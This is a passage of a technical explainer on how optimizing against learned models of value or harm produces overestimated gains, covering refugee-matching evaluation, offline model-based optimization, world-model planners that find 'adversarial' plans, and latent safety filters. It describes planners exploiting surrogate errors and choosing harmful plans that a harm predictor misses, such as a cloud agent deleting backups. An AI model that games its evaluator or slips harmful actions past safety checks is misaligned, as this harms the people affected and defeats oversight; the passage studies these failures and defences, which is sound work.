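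This is a good model by ordinary measures, with an R² of 0.96 and a typical error (the root mean squared error) of $58. A second sample would give the same line, because the data are unlimited. Bastani and colleagues also count the model as calibrated, but it is calibrated only on average. The average gap between prediction and outcome is about $12, but the largest is $995. A developer who checked the top 1% of predictions separately would find this large gap, although the same check would find nothing in the earlier harm-score example.

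The second case shows how regularization causes the bias described in the previous section. In the historical data, almost everyone went to city B. A personal characteristic x, which averages zero, changes a person's outcome by b·x in either city, so no assignment can raise the average outcome. But with so few people in city A, the data barely show whether x matters in both cities or only in city B. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect evenly, with a coefficient of b/2 on x in both cities and an additional b/2 in city B.

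The two halves add up to the right answer for city B, so the model is accurate on historical data, but it predicts only half the effect for city A. A person with x = −1 has a true outcome of −b in both cities, but the model predicts −b in B and −b/2 in A. The policy therefore sends this person to A, for a predicted gain of b/2. Averaged over everyone, the predicted gain is about 0.2b and the true gain is zero. With enough people in city A, the model would separate the two effects and the false gain would disappear.

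Evaluating the chosen actions with a second model, trained on an independent sample, corrects for only part of the first model's error. That error has a part due to the particular training sample and a systematic part that recurs whenever someone trains the same kind of model on the same kind of data. The sampling part averages out in the evaluation because the choice didn't depend on the second sample's noise. The systematic part is the same in both models, so the second model overrates the same actions as the first.

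Suppose ten actions are equally good, and each part of the error in their estimates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $200. The total error then has a standard deviation of $283, and the formula from the previous section gives an expected disappointment of about $435. If the developer evaluates the chosen action with a second model, that model's estimate is still about $218 too high on average. If the errors are purely systematic, the second model removes none of the disappointment.

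### Refugee matching, simulated and measured

The refugee simulation from the previous section tests these arguments on a problem where model-based studies had reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of employment is the average of a personal effect and a city effect, and every city is full, so moving people between cities changes who finds work but not the expected number who do. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, assigned 1,000 new ones to 43 cities, and repeated the evaluation 250 times.

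The false gain of around 60% came from gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees and that the original study had also used. A regularized logistic regression and a type of random forest showed moderate bias. Retraining the models on resampled versions of the data reduced the false gain for the boosted trees, though it remained large, and did not reduce it for the logistic regression. The researchers warn against ranking the three methods on these results, because other versions of the simulation produced a different order.

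As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, the simulation doesn't show that the original matching algorithm failed. Testing that requires an estimate based on measured outcomes. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) uses only the people who were historically assigned to the city that the new policy would choose, and weights each one by one divided by the probability of that assignment. If the historical probabilities are known and the policy was not trained on the same people, the estimate is unbiased regardless of the quality of the predictive model.

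The disadvantage is that the estimate is noisy. If each person were equally likely to go to any of 43 cities, only about 23 of 1,000 people would have gone where the new policy sends them, and an employment rate calculated from 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Augmented IPW (AIPW) usually reduces the noise by starting from the model's predictions and correcting them with the errors measured on those matching cases.

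Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the original researchers, who responded with estimates of this kind. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, re-evaluated the 2018 assignments and a newer set. Without the matching algorithm, employment was 33.7% in the first set and 34.2% in the second. The estimated gains, in percentage points and with 95% confidence intervals, were:

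| Method | Original data and models | Newer data and models |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| AIPW | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Other variants, such as merging the smallest locations, gave gains of similar size, and most intervals excluded zero. Bansak and colleagues conclude that optimistic selection did not produce the original gains. They suggest that their models may have offset the bias from selection by understating the differences between cities, because boosted trees shrink predictions towards the average and Bayesian models do something similar.

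The new estimates make it less likely that the whole gain was false, but they are too imprecise to pin down the bias. On the original data, the AIPW interval is consistent with the model's figure of 13.2 points being anywhere from 18 points too high to 10 points too low. Bastani and colleagues describe this as typical of medium-sized datasets, which have enough records to train a model that looks accurate, stable and calibrated, but too few matching cases to check the decisions it recommends.

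## Optimizing against a learned model of value

So far the agent has chosen from a list of candidates. Many systems instead search, starting from one action and repeatedly changing it to raise its estimated value. A server with 60 settings and ten options for each has 10^60 configurations, and a surrogate model can score millions of them in the time it takes to test one on a real machine.

When the surrogate learns only from old records, researchers call this offline model-based optimization. It goes as follows:

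1. Collect a fixed dataset of designs with measured values. A design is whatever the search can change, such as a protein sequence, the shape of a robot or a server configuration.
2. Fit a surrogate V, usually a neural network, by minimizing its average squared error on these records.
3. Start from a good record and change the design to raise V. Gradient ascent repeats the step x_new = x + η∇V(x), where the gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest and η sets the step size. Evolutionary search makes random variants, keeps those with the highest V, and varies them again.

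The true value μ of the result is measured only after the search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) review the field in *Offline Model-Based Optimization* and call its main failure "objective hacking", in which the search exploits the surrogate's errors on candidates outside the data. The ceiling 1 − (1 − α)^N from the previous section does not apply here, because a search can build candidates that the source of the holdout data would never produce.

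### How the search leaves the data

Suppose that engineers always cut a server's processor capacity and memory by the same percentage, up to 30%, and that each 1% cut to both saved $20 a month. A surrogate that credits the whole $20 to the processor fits every record exactly, and so does one that credits $10 to each. In truth each contributes $10, but an imbalance between the two slows the server, at a cost of $0.50 times the square of the difference in percentage points. If the fitted surrogate is the one that credits only the processor, gradient ascent from the 30% record cuts only the processor:

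| Processor cut | Memory cut | Predicted saving V | True saving μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | $600 | $600 |
| 40% | 30% | $800 | $650 |
| 50% | 30% | $1,000 | $600 |
| 60% | 30% | $1,200 | $450 |
| 70% | 30% | $1,400 | $200 |
| 80% | 30% | $1,600 | −$150 |

The predicted saving keeps rising, while the true saving peaks at $650 and then falls below zero. Testing the model on holdout data from the same records would reveal no error.

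The search moved outside the range of the data because V rose fastest in a direction the engineers had never tried. The errors there are large because the records don't constrain V when the two cuts differ. A surrogate that attributed everything to memory would be wrong in the opposite way, but the search would then cut only memory, with the same result.

This holds more generally. Let e = V − μ be the surrogate's error. For a small step of gradient ascent,

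change in μ ≈ η(|∇μ|² + ∇μ·∇e), and change in e ≈ η(|∇e|² + ∇μ·∇e).

If the slope of the error is unrelated to the true slope, the shared term ∇μ·∇e is zero on average. The error then grows by an average of η|∇e|² per step, and because this is a square, it grows whichever way the surrogate is wrong. In the first step of the server example, |∇μ|² and |∇e|² are equal, so half of the predicted gain is error. Near the best true design, |∇μ|² is close to zero, so almost all further predicted gain is error.

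|∇e|² sums over all the settings, so it tends to be larger when the data don't determine the separate effects of many settings. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe this as typical. Valid designs often occupy a thin region of a high-dimensional space, and a search that leaves that region can end at invalid designs.

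A surrogate's errors can be concentrated in a small part of the data. In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) searched for molecules with a high penalized logP, a score that rewards molecules that repel water, are easy to make and contain few rings. Only 2.7% of the molecules in the data had two or more carbon rings. The surrogate's typical error was 25.5 on these molecules and 4.6 overall, so they account for about 83% of the total squared error.

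An unconstrained search proposed a molecule with two rings. Over ten runs, its top-ranked designs had an average true score of −52.5, while the best molecule in the data scored 11.3. Yao and colleagues suggest that the search failed because the data contained few molecules with rings.

### Conservative Objective Models

Conservative Objective Models (COMs), the method of Trabucco and colleagues, lower the surrogate's predictions at the designs that a search would reach. Training repeats these steps:

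1. Draw some records, and from each one run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current V. Call the end points the climbed designs.
2. Compute the loss ½·(average squared error on the records) + λ·(average V at the climbed designs − average V at the records).
3. Adjust the network slightly to reduce this loss.
4. Return to step 1, since the changed surrogate leads the ascent to different designs.

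After training, the final search starts from the best record and climbs V for the same 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where training lowered V.

The penalty weight λ sets how strongly training lowers V at the climbed designs relative to the records. A penalty on the climbed designs alone could lower predictions everywhere, including where the data support them. The penalty therefore subtracts the average V at the records, so adding a constant to V leaves the penalty unchanged.

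In the server example, this corrects the surrogate. Training can lower V at the climbed designs, without changing it at any record, by moving credit from the processor to memory. This continues until the credit is split evenly, and the next search then cuts processor and memory together.

A simplified calculation shows how large the correction is. Suppose V could take any value at each design separately, and hold the climbed designs fixed. The loss is then smallest at

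V = μ − λ(r − 1),

where r is how many times more often the design occurs among the climbed designs than among the records. With λ = $50, a design that occurs five times as often gets an estimate $200 below its true value. A record that the ascent never reaches gets one $50 above. For a design absent from the records, r is infinite, and only the smoothness of the network stops V from falling without limit.

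Averaged over the climbed designs, V in this formula is never above μ. Trabucco and colleagues prove a similar statement for neural networks: if λ is large enough and training runs to its limit, the average V at the climbed designs is at most their average true value. They assume that

- the true value changes at a limited rate as the design changes, and V has a limit on its rate too, but a much higher one;
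- the network is so wide that its output responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights;
- the ascent includes some random noise, so that it could reach any design.

The proof shows only that V doesn't overestimate the climbed designs on average, although the paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that it never overestimates designs near the data. If V underestimates half of the climbed designs by $300 and overestimates the other half by $100, the bound holds, but an agent that picks the design with the highest estimate may well pick an overestimated one. The bound for the final design also needs an extra allowance, which depends on that design's distance from the other climbed designs. A lower bound also doesn't limit regret, because the penalty lowers V wherever the ascent leads, including at designs that are better than the records.

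### Smoother surrogates and source critics

*RoMA* (robust model adaptation; Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) targets the steep false slopes that misdirect the search. It first trains the surrogate to stay accurate under random noise in its inputs and the worst-case small change to its weights. Before each search step, it then adjusts the weights within a small range to make V flatter at the current design without changing its prediction there by much.

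Flattening also helps in the server example because, among surrogates that fit all the records, the one that splits the credit evenly has the smallest gradient. The method relies on the true function being smooth, and Trabucco and colleagues warn that it may not help otherwise. For example, a server's performance isn't smooth if it works normally until its memory runs out and then crashes.

Yao and colleagues leave the surrogate as it is and change what the search maximizes. They train a second network, the source critic c, to give high scores to designs that resemble the records and low scores to those the search generates. The search then maximizes

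V(x) − λ·(average c over the records − c(x)).

At λ = 0, the method simply searches on the surrogate, while a very large λ makes it imitate the records. The method repeatedly resets λ during the search, without any real evaluations, by trying 200 values and choosing the one that maximizes an approximate version of the constrained problem.

COMs penalize designs where V is high, even close to the data. The critic instead penalizes unfamiliar designs, including those whose value V predicts accurately. In the server example, the critic would lower the score of any configuration with unequal cuts. It would also discourage the search from cutting both by 50%, which is also missing from the records but would save $1,000.

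### What Design-Bench measured

Most of the evidence comes from Design-Bench, a set of tasks that Trabucco and three colleagues assembled. For most tasks, they withheld the best designs so that a method could find better ones than it was given. In TF Bind 8, for example, researchers had measured how strongly every DNA sequence of length eight binds to a particular protein, and Design-Bench gave the methods only the lower-scoring half. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its main score was the true value of the best one.

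An agent that acts on one proposal should expect something closer to the median. Trabucco and colleagues reported both in 2021, on a scale where 1 is usually the best score in the full dataset:

| Task | Best visible record | Plain gradient ascent, best of 128 | Plain gradient ascent, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Ant robot shape | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
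| D'Kitty robot shape | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Hopping robot controller | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The conservative penalty greatly improved results on the three robot tasks and made them somewhat worse on the other two. Even with the penalty, the typical proposal was clearly better than the best record in the visible data only on TF Bind 8. COMs looked much stronger by the main reported measure, averaging 0.985 over seven tasks against 0.750 for plain gradient ascent.

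Trabucco and colleagues also tracked the true value during the search. It stayed high with COMs, but with a plain surrogate it was good at a hand-picked number of steps and soon fell if the search continued, as in the server example.

RoMA's test used six tasks in a different version of the benchmark, so its scores can't be compared with those in the table. With the best record set to 1, RoMA's best-of-128 average was 1.705, compared with 1.589 for COMs and 1.237 for plain gradient ascent. Part of RoMA's lead over COMs comes from the hopping robot task, where the two differed by much less than the variation between runs.

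Yao and colleagues later compared these methods on eight tasks, five of them from Design-Bench, and ranked them both on a single proposed design and on the best of 128. On single designs, Bayesian optimization with the source critic had the best average rank (3.8), followed by COMs (5.5). RoMA averaged 9.4, slightly worse than plain gradient ascent at 9.0. COMs failed badly on one task, a standard test function with only two variables, where their design scored −3,099 and the best record scored −13.

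The number of designs that someone can test matters as much as the method. On the molecule task, the averages were:

| Search method | True score of one design | Best true score of 128 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization, no penalty | −52.5 | 135.3 |
| Bayesian optimization with source critic | 21.3 | 122.1 |
| COMs | 30.8 | 42.0 |

The search without a penalty gave the worst single design of the three but the best result after 128 tests. Testing removes the designs that the surrogate overrated, so a laboratory that can run 128 experiments may want little or no penalty. An agent that carries out its first proposal on a live system can't filter out overrated proposals this way.

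The benchmark's "true" values are also imperfect. For proteins, superconductors and one of the DNA tasks, they come from another learned model fitted to the full data. On the protein and DNA tasks, these models' rankings correlate at about 0.85 with held-out measurements. A high score may therefore mean a design exploits an error that both models share. Yu and colleagues list the lack of physical experiments as a limitation of their results.

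### Why the ranking near the top matters

A search only compares estimates, so an error that is the same for every design raises the squared error but doesn't change which design is chosen. Average squared error also gives most weight to the kinds of design that are common in the records, where very good designs are rare or missing.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, therefore judge a surrogate V by its ranking error, the probability that V fails to rank a random near-optimal design above a random worse one. A design is near-optimal if its true value is within a chosen margin of the best.

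Small squared errors do limit the ranking error, but only if they are small in the right places. Suppose each near-optimal design is worth at least γ more than each of the others. To reverse a pair, the two errors must differ by at least γ, so at least one of them must be γ/2 or more. This gives

ranking error ≤ (4/γ²) × (mean squared error on near-optimal designs + mean squared error on the rest).

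If the typical error is $50 in both groups, the bound is 50% for γ = $200 and 200% for γ = $100. The second bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. The bound gives the near-optimal designs as much weight as all the others combined, although the records may contain no near-optimal designs.

Lyu and colleagues then train the surrogate on pairs of records, with a loss that requires V to score the better record higher by a margin. Most pairs combine a record from the high-scoring part of the data with one from the rest. They argue that ranking beats regression because it has a tighter error bound under certain conditions, including a small γ and a moderate shift between the data and the best designs. A tighter upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is smaller, so much of the argument depends on the experiments.

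On five Design-Bench tasks, the 2026 paper's method had the best average rank among seven methods published since 2024, 1.6 against 2.6 for an earlier ranking method. The differences in score were often smaller than the variation between runs. The best of 128 designs scored 0.94 on the ant robot, against 0.29 for plain gradient ascent in 2021, and 0.96 on D'Kitty, against 0.87. Scores were nearly the same on superconductors (0.51 against 0.52) and TF Bind 8 (0.99 against 0.98). The 2026 paper does not report scores for single designs in this comparison.

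Ranking error is still an average, so it can be low even when a single mistake decides the choice. In the previous section's example of 1,000 actions with one overrated, the ranking error is 0.2%, yet the agent picks the overrated action. A surrogate trained only to rank also has no fixed scale, so an owner can't use its output to judge whether a saving exceeds $1,000.

Better training can't make up for data that lie far from the best designs. Lyu and colleagues' bound on ranking error grows with the average distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. On a two-variable test function, the measured ranking error also grew with distance for all three surrogates they tried. Kim and colleagues list better uncertainty estimates and more realistic benchmarks among the field's open problems.

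### Choosing the settings without real evaluations

A builder has to decide how strong the penalty should be, how far from the records the search may go and how many steps it may take. The ordinary ways of tuning a model don't help with these choices. Holdout error can't distinguish between the two server surrogates, since both fit the records perfectly. Choosing the settings that give the highest final value of V would mislead the builder, because a search with no penalty and many steps will usually reach the highest V.

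If the penalty weight λ is too small, V still overestimates the designs that the search reaches, and if it is too large, the search stays at the recorded designs. Trabucco and colleagues adjust λ during training so that V's average over the designs the search reaches exceeds its average over the recorded designs by at most 0.5 standard deviations of the recorded values for continuous designs, or 2 for discrete ones. These defaults worked across their tasks, but the researchers could check them against the benchmark's true scores, and someone with a new problem has no such scores to check against. Yao and colleagues found that no fixed weight on the source critic was best on all eight of their tasks.

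A tight limit on how far the search can move from the data keeps it where the surrogate has training data, but also keeps it from designs much better than the recorded ones. The right distance depends on how quickly the surrogate's errors grow outside the data, which the records alone can't show. One test is to hide the best records, train the surrogate on the rest and check whether it ranks the hidden ones near the top. This tests extrapolation only as far as the hidden records.

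COMs use 50 search steps, the same number as in training. RoMA uses 300 on every task, and Yu and colleagues found its results stable up to 500. The number of steps matters much more with a plain surrogate. In the server example, a search that stops at a 40% processor cut ends $50 above the starting point, while one that continues to 80% ends $750 below it.

A few real evaluations can answer questions that the existing records can't. Measuring the true saving in a sandbox at cuts of 40% and 50% would show that the saving had started to fall, even as V rose by another $200. Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two modes by using the available real tests on designs that look promising but uncertain, then making the final decision with offline optimization on the enlarged dataset.

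If the builder can't test a proposed design, they can still compare it with the best design on record. That design has at least been measured, though its recorded value may also be too high. On the hopping-robot task, each recorded score came from a single simulated run, so the top score among 3,200 records is probably partly due to luck.

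## Planning under a learned predictor of harm

A builder can restrain the searches of the previous section with a harm predictor. The planner then applies the harm-threshold rule to whole plans, meaning sequences of actions. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, write this rule as

maximize J(a) over action sequences a, subject to J_c(a) < d,

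where J is the predicted return, J_c the predicted total harm and d the threshold. They note that a standard planner of this kind, the constrained cross-entropy method, treats both predictions as exact.

A harmful plan passes the threshold only if the predictor underestimates its harm. If harmful plans also tend to have high estimated values, a planner that maximizes value among the plans that pass is in effect searching for harmful plans that the predictor misses. Someone trying to get a profitable but harmful plan past the predictor would run the same search, but the planner can run it without anyone intending an attack.

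### One missed plan in 10,000

Suppose that 1% of the cloud agent's candidate plans are harmful, and that the predictor misses 1% of those and never blocks a safe plan. On average, one candidate in 10,000 is harmful and passes. Suppose also that every harmful plan has a higher estimated value than every safe one, perhaps because deleting backups saves the most money. The planner then chooses a missed harmful plan whenever the pool contains one. With N independent candidates, the probability of this is the earlier ceiling, 1 − (1 − α)^N, with α = 0.01%. It is about 1% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 10,000.

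The result depends on the link between value and harm. The next table keeps the same predictor but assumes that estimated values are normally distributed, with the same spread for safe and harmful plans. It gives the chance that the chosen plan is harmful:

| Average lead of harmful plans in estimated value | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.08% | 0.3% |
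| 2 standard deviations | 0.3% | 4% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.7% | 19% |
| Every harmful plan above every safe one | 1% | 63% |

If harm and value are unrelated, a larger pool of plans doesn't increase the risk of choosing a harmful one. If harmful plans tend to have lower values, for example because a crash also ends the task, a larger pool reduces that risk.

Latyshev and colleagues' results suggest that high return and harm can be strongly linked. They tested planners on seven simulated robot tasks with hazards, and the planner that ignored harm earned the highest return on all seven. On one task it earned a return of 27.4 and caused 179 units of harm per episode, while their safe planner earned 13.7 and caused 4.8. On an easier version of that task the returns were nearly equal (27.5 and 26.9), but the planner that ignored harm still caused 52 units of harm, compared with 1.5 for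 the safe planner.

A fixed threshold was hard to set because low thresholds stopped the agent from exploring and higher ones sharply increased violations. Training the harm predictor on the lowest of several harm estimates also increased violations, a small-scale case of the optimizer's curse, because the lowest estimate tends to be too low.

Their own method takes the threshold from a separately trained safe policy. The agent uses the planner's action only if its predicted return is at least as high as that of the policy's action and its predicted harm is no higher. A plan can still pass this comparison if the model underestimates its harm. In these experiments the agent also learned from five million steps of its own experience, including violations, which would be unacceptable on a live system.

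### Planning in a learned world model

Robots and other agents that plan several steps ahead often use a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Many world models work on a latent state, a list of numbers into which an encoder network compresses a camera image. A common planner is the cross-entropy method (CEM):

1. Sample several hundred action sequences from a normal distribution.
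2. Roll the model forward along each sequence, feeding every predicted state back in to predict the next.
3. Score each sequence, for example by the distance between its predicted final state and the goal. Under a harm constraint, drop the sequences whose predicted harm is too high.
4. Keep the best tenth or so, fit a new normal distribution to them, and return to step 1.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead averages all the samples, giving more weight to those with better scores. Gradient-based planning differentiates the score with respect to the actions and adjusts them directly. With any of these planners, the agent may carry out only the first part of the plan and then plan again from what it observes.

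These planners base new candidates on earlier ones, whereas the example assumed independent candidates. Once CEM finds a high-value plan whose harm the predictor misses, it samples more plans nearby, and the predictor is likely to miss their harm too. A gradient-based planner with a penalty on predicted harm changes the plan to lower the prediction, even if the true harm stays the same.

Errors also compound along a plan. If the model errs by at most ε at each step and multiplies any existing error by at most L, the error after H steps is at most ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)). With ε = 1 cm and L = 1.2, this bound is 26 cm after 10 steps and 1.9 m after 20. In an arbitrary plan, errors from different steps may partly cancel, but a planner favours plans whose errors add up to move the predicted outcome toward the goal. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes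 both the accumulation of errors and the preference for over-optimistic predictions, and notes that neither requires an attacker.

The errors can be extreme when the planner can adjust states as well as actions. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026), a tiny change to the state input made a world model predict that the goal was one step away, even from a distant state. The paper's planner therefore blocks gradients through the state inputs and uses only those through the actions.

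### When a longer search gives a worse plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners exploit three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to when executed, and genuine if it reaches the goal when executed. They ran the planner once on each problem and executed its current plan in the simulator after every iteration. The adversarial rate is the share of problems that the final plan fails to solve, counting only problems that the plan from at least one iteration solved.

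In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. When CEM planned with the DINO-WM world model, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The search found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but by iteration 30 it had lost the plans for 64 of them. Stopping at the best iteration would recover only part of this loss, solving about 83 problems, because the search finds and loses working plans at different times on different problems.

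The researchers also compared candidates within the same iteration. At iteration 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference. At iteration 20, it was only 44%, so the planner was selecting mostly on model error.

Tian and colleagues found that none of the scores they tested reliably detected adversarial plans. They measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where random guessing would give 50%. The predicted cost did so 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. No other score exceeded 63%, including measures of how unusual the predicted states or the planned actions were. The search had driven every plan towards a prediction that looked like success, whether or not the plan worked.

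Clipping, which keeps each action within the range of the training data, removed only some of the adversarial plans. It lowered the adversarial rate of CEM from 52% to 37% on Wall and from 7% to 1% on TwoRoom, another navigation task, but left it at 16% on Cube, where only 3% of the planned actions were out of range before clipping. The remaining adversarial plans combined in-range actions in ways that the model mispredicts. Clipping also lowered success on TwoRoom from 77% to 70% and on Cube from 64% to 61%.

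### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues' repair, the round-trip check, compares a plan's actions with its predicted states. A small second network, trained on real transitions, estimates the actions that led from one state to the next. The planner adds the mismatch between these estimates and the planned actions to the predicted cost. If a plan includes a large push but the predicted states show a small movement, the network estimates a small push and the plan's score gets worse.

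These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, its estimates explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while a network that estimated the five actions separately did no better than guessing their average. The check adds 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time and leaves the world model unchanged.

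The table gives each planner's adversarial rate without the check and its success rate without replanning. In PushT the agent pushes a block, in Reacher it moves a jointed arm, and in PointMaze it steers through a maze.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
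| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
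| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helped most where the adversarial rate was high. In the last six rows it brought no significant gain and sometimes lowered success, so a builder should run the test first. Tian and colleagues suggest using about 50 problems. The check also did little on Reacher, where the adversarial rate was high but the arm's motion does not depend simply on the sum of the actions. Nor can the check detect a plan whose predicted states fit its actions but are still wrong, such as a predicted path through an obstacle that the model has failed to represent.

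The high rate on Wall came from a mistake in the published training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both scales, its error on validation data looked normal, and the planner exploited the discrepancy by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions lowered CEM's adversarial rate to 5% and raised success to 82%. The round-trip check, which doesn't require knowing about the mistake, achieved 10% and 76%. Penalizing plans on which five world models disagree gave only 61% success.

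Replanning hides many of these failures because an agent that ends up in the wrong place can try again. With replanning, CEM succeeded on 88% of Wall problems without the check and 89% with it, partly because the standard protocol stops each search after 10 iterations. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. These tasks measure only failure to reach a goal, whereas an agent that causes harm, for example by deleting the wrong disks, may be unable to recover by planning again.

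### Training on the plans that the planner finds

Another idea is to collect plans that mislead the model and train it on their true outcomes. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues tried this with DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025). They repeatedly ran the gradient-based planner, executed its plans in a simulator, added the true outcomes to the training data and retrained the model. Unlike COMs, this method measures the true outcomes of the plans that the search reaches.

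According to the revised paper, this raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88% but did not improve it on PushT (76%) or Wall (80%). It also did not close the gap between the predicted distance to the goal and the distance measured in the simulator. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data is not the main problem and point to the predicted cost as a function of the actions. This function has many false minima where a gradient-based planner gets stuck, and the extra data did not make it smoother.

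Their second method did better. It makes the small changes to recorded states and actions that most increase the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway. Success rose to 98% on PointMaze, 96% on Wall and 92% on PushT, and results also improved on three other simulated tasks. The method needs no simulator, but changes that are too large make the model worse.

Agrawal and colleagues also report practically no gap between prediction and simulation for CEM on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues likewise found an adversarial rate of 0% for CEM on that task, but they found rates of 52% on Wall and 47% on Reacher, so the result doesn't hold for every task.

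### Latent safety filters

A safety filter can check each action after the planner has proposed it. A latent safety filter does this with a safety value S(z), the lowest safety margin that the robot will reach from latent state z if it acts as safely as possible from then on. A learned classifier supplies the margin l(z) of a single state, which is negative for a failure. Leaving out discounting, the safety value satisfies

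S(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of S(next state) }.

Before each action, the filter predicts the next state. If S in that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it follows a fallback policy trained to keep S high. Both S and the fallback policy are trained inside the world model, so they inherit its errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a dangerous zone. When the model simulated the car entering the zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

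The UNISafe filter treats high uncertainty as a failure in itself. Several networks predict the next latent state, and if their disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter gives that state a negative margin. Because this happens during the training of S, the fallback policy also learns to avoid unfamiliar states. A conformal bound sets the threshold so that few familiar transitions exceed it. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar transitions.

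In a simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The results over 1,000 starting positions were:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

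The cruder measure also counts randomness in the environment as uncertainty, so the filter intervenes even where the model has plenty of data.

Disagreement between the networks doesn't reveal errors that they all share. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks had all learned the old speed, so they disagreed no more inside the zone than outside, and the car using the UNISafe filter crashed. Another filter adjusts its threshold when the safety value is inconsistent with that value's training target. It also failed to react, because the safety value was consistent with the wrong model.

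Cao and Bansal measure the model's error directly. At each step, their filter:

1. computes the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new observation;
2. sets a radius from the past distances, up to a fixed maximum;
3. finds the lowest safety value within this radius of the next predicted state;
4. switches to the fallback policy if that value is too low.

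The filter sets the radius using adaptive conformal inference, a version of the conformal method that corrects itself during use. With a target error rate of 20% and a step size of 0.05, the filter starts with the 80th percentile of past distances. The percentile rises by 4 points each time a new distance falls outside the radius and drops by 1 point each time one falls inside. In the slippery zone, the distances grew sharply, the radius expanded, and the car turned away in time.

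The accompanying guarantee is loose. With Cao and Bansal's settings for a simulated robot arm, the distance exceeds the radius on at most 30% + 17/T of the T steps in 95% of runs, or 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. The guarantee covers the world model's errors, not the robot's failures. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which Cao and Bansal acknowledge may not hold once the fallback policy intervenes.

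An experiment compared UNISafe, a new filter and two others in 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. On ordinary throws, all four prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many, but the other two prevented very few. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the other three prevented half as many failures as the new filter. UNISafe was too cautious in a simulated task with a shifted world model, where it had the fewest failures but often stalled the robot.

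The new filter reacts only after the model has made an error, so it can't prevent harm from the first surprising step. It has time to respond when a robot drifts towards an obstacle over many steps, but not when a cloud agent is about to delete a disk, unless earlier and less dangerous actions have already exposed the error.

### The cost in refused safe actions

Any filter can avoid harm by refusing nearly everything, so a builder needs to know how many safe actions it refuses at a given rate of missed hazards. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trace some of these refusals to the latent state. If the encoder gives a safe scene and a dangerous one the same latent state, the filter must accept an action in both or refuse it in both.

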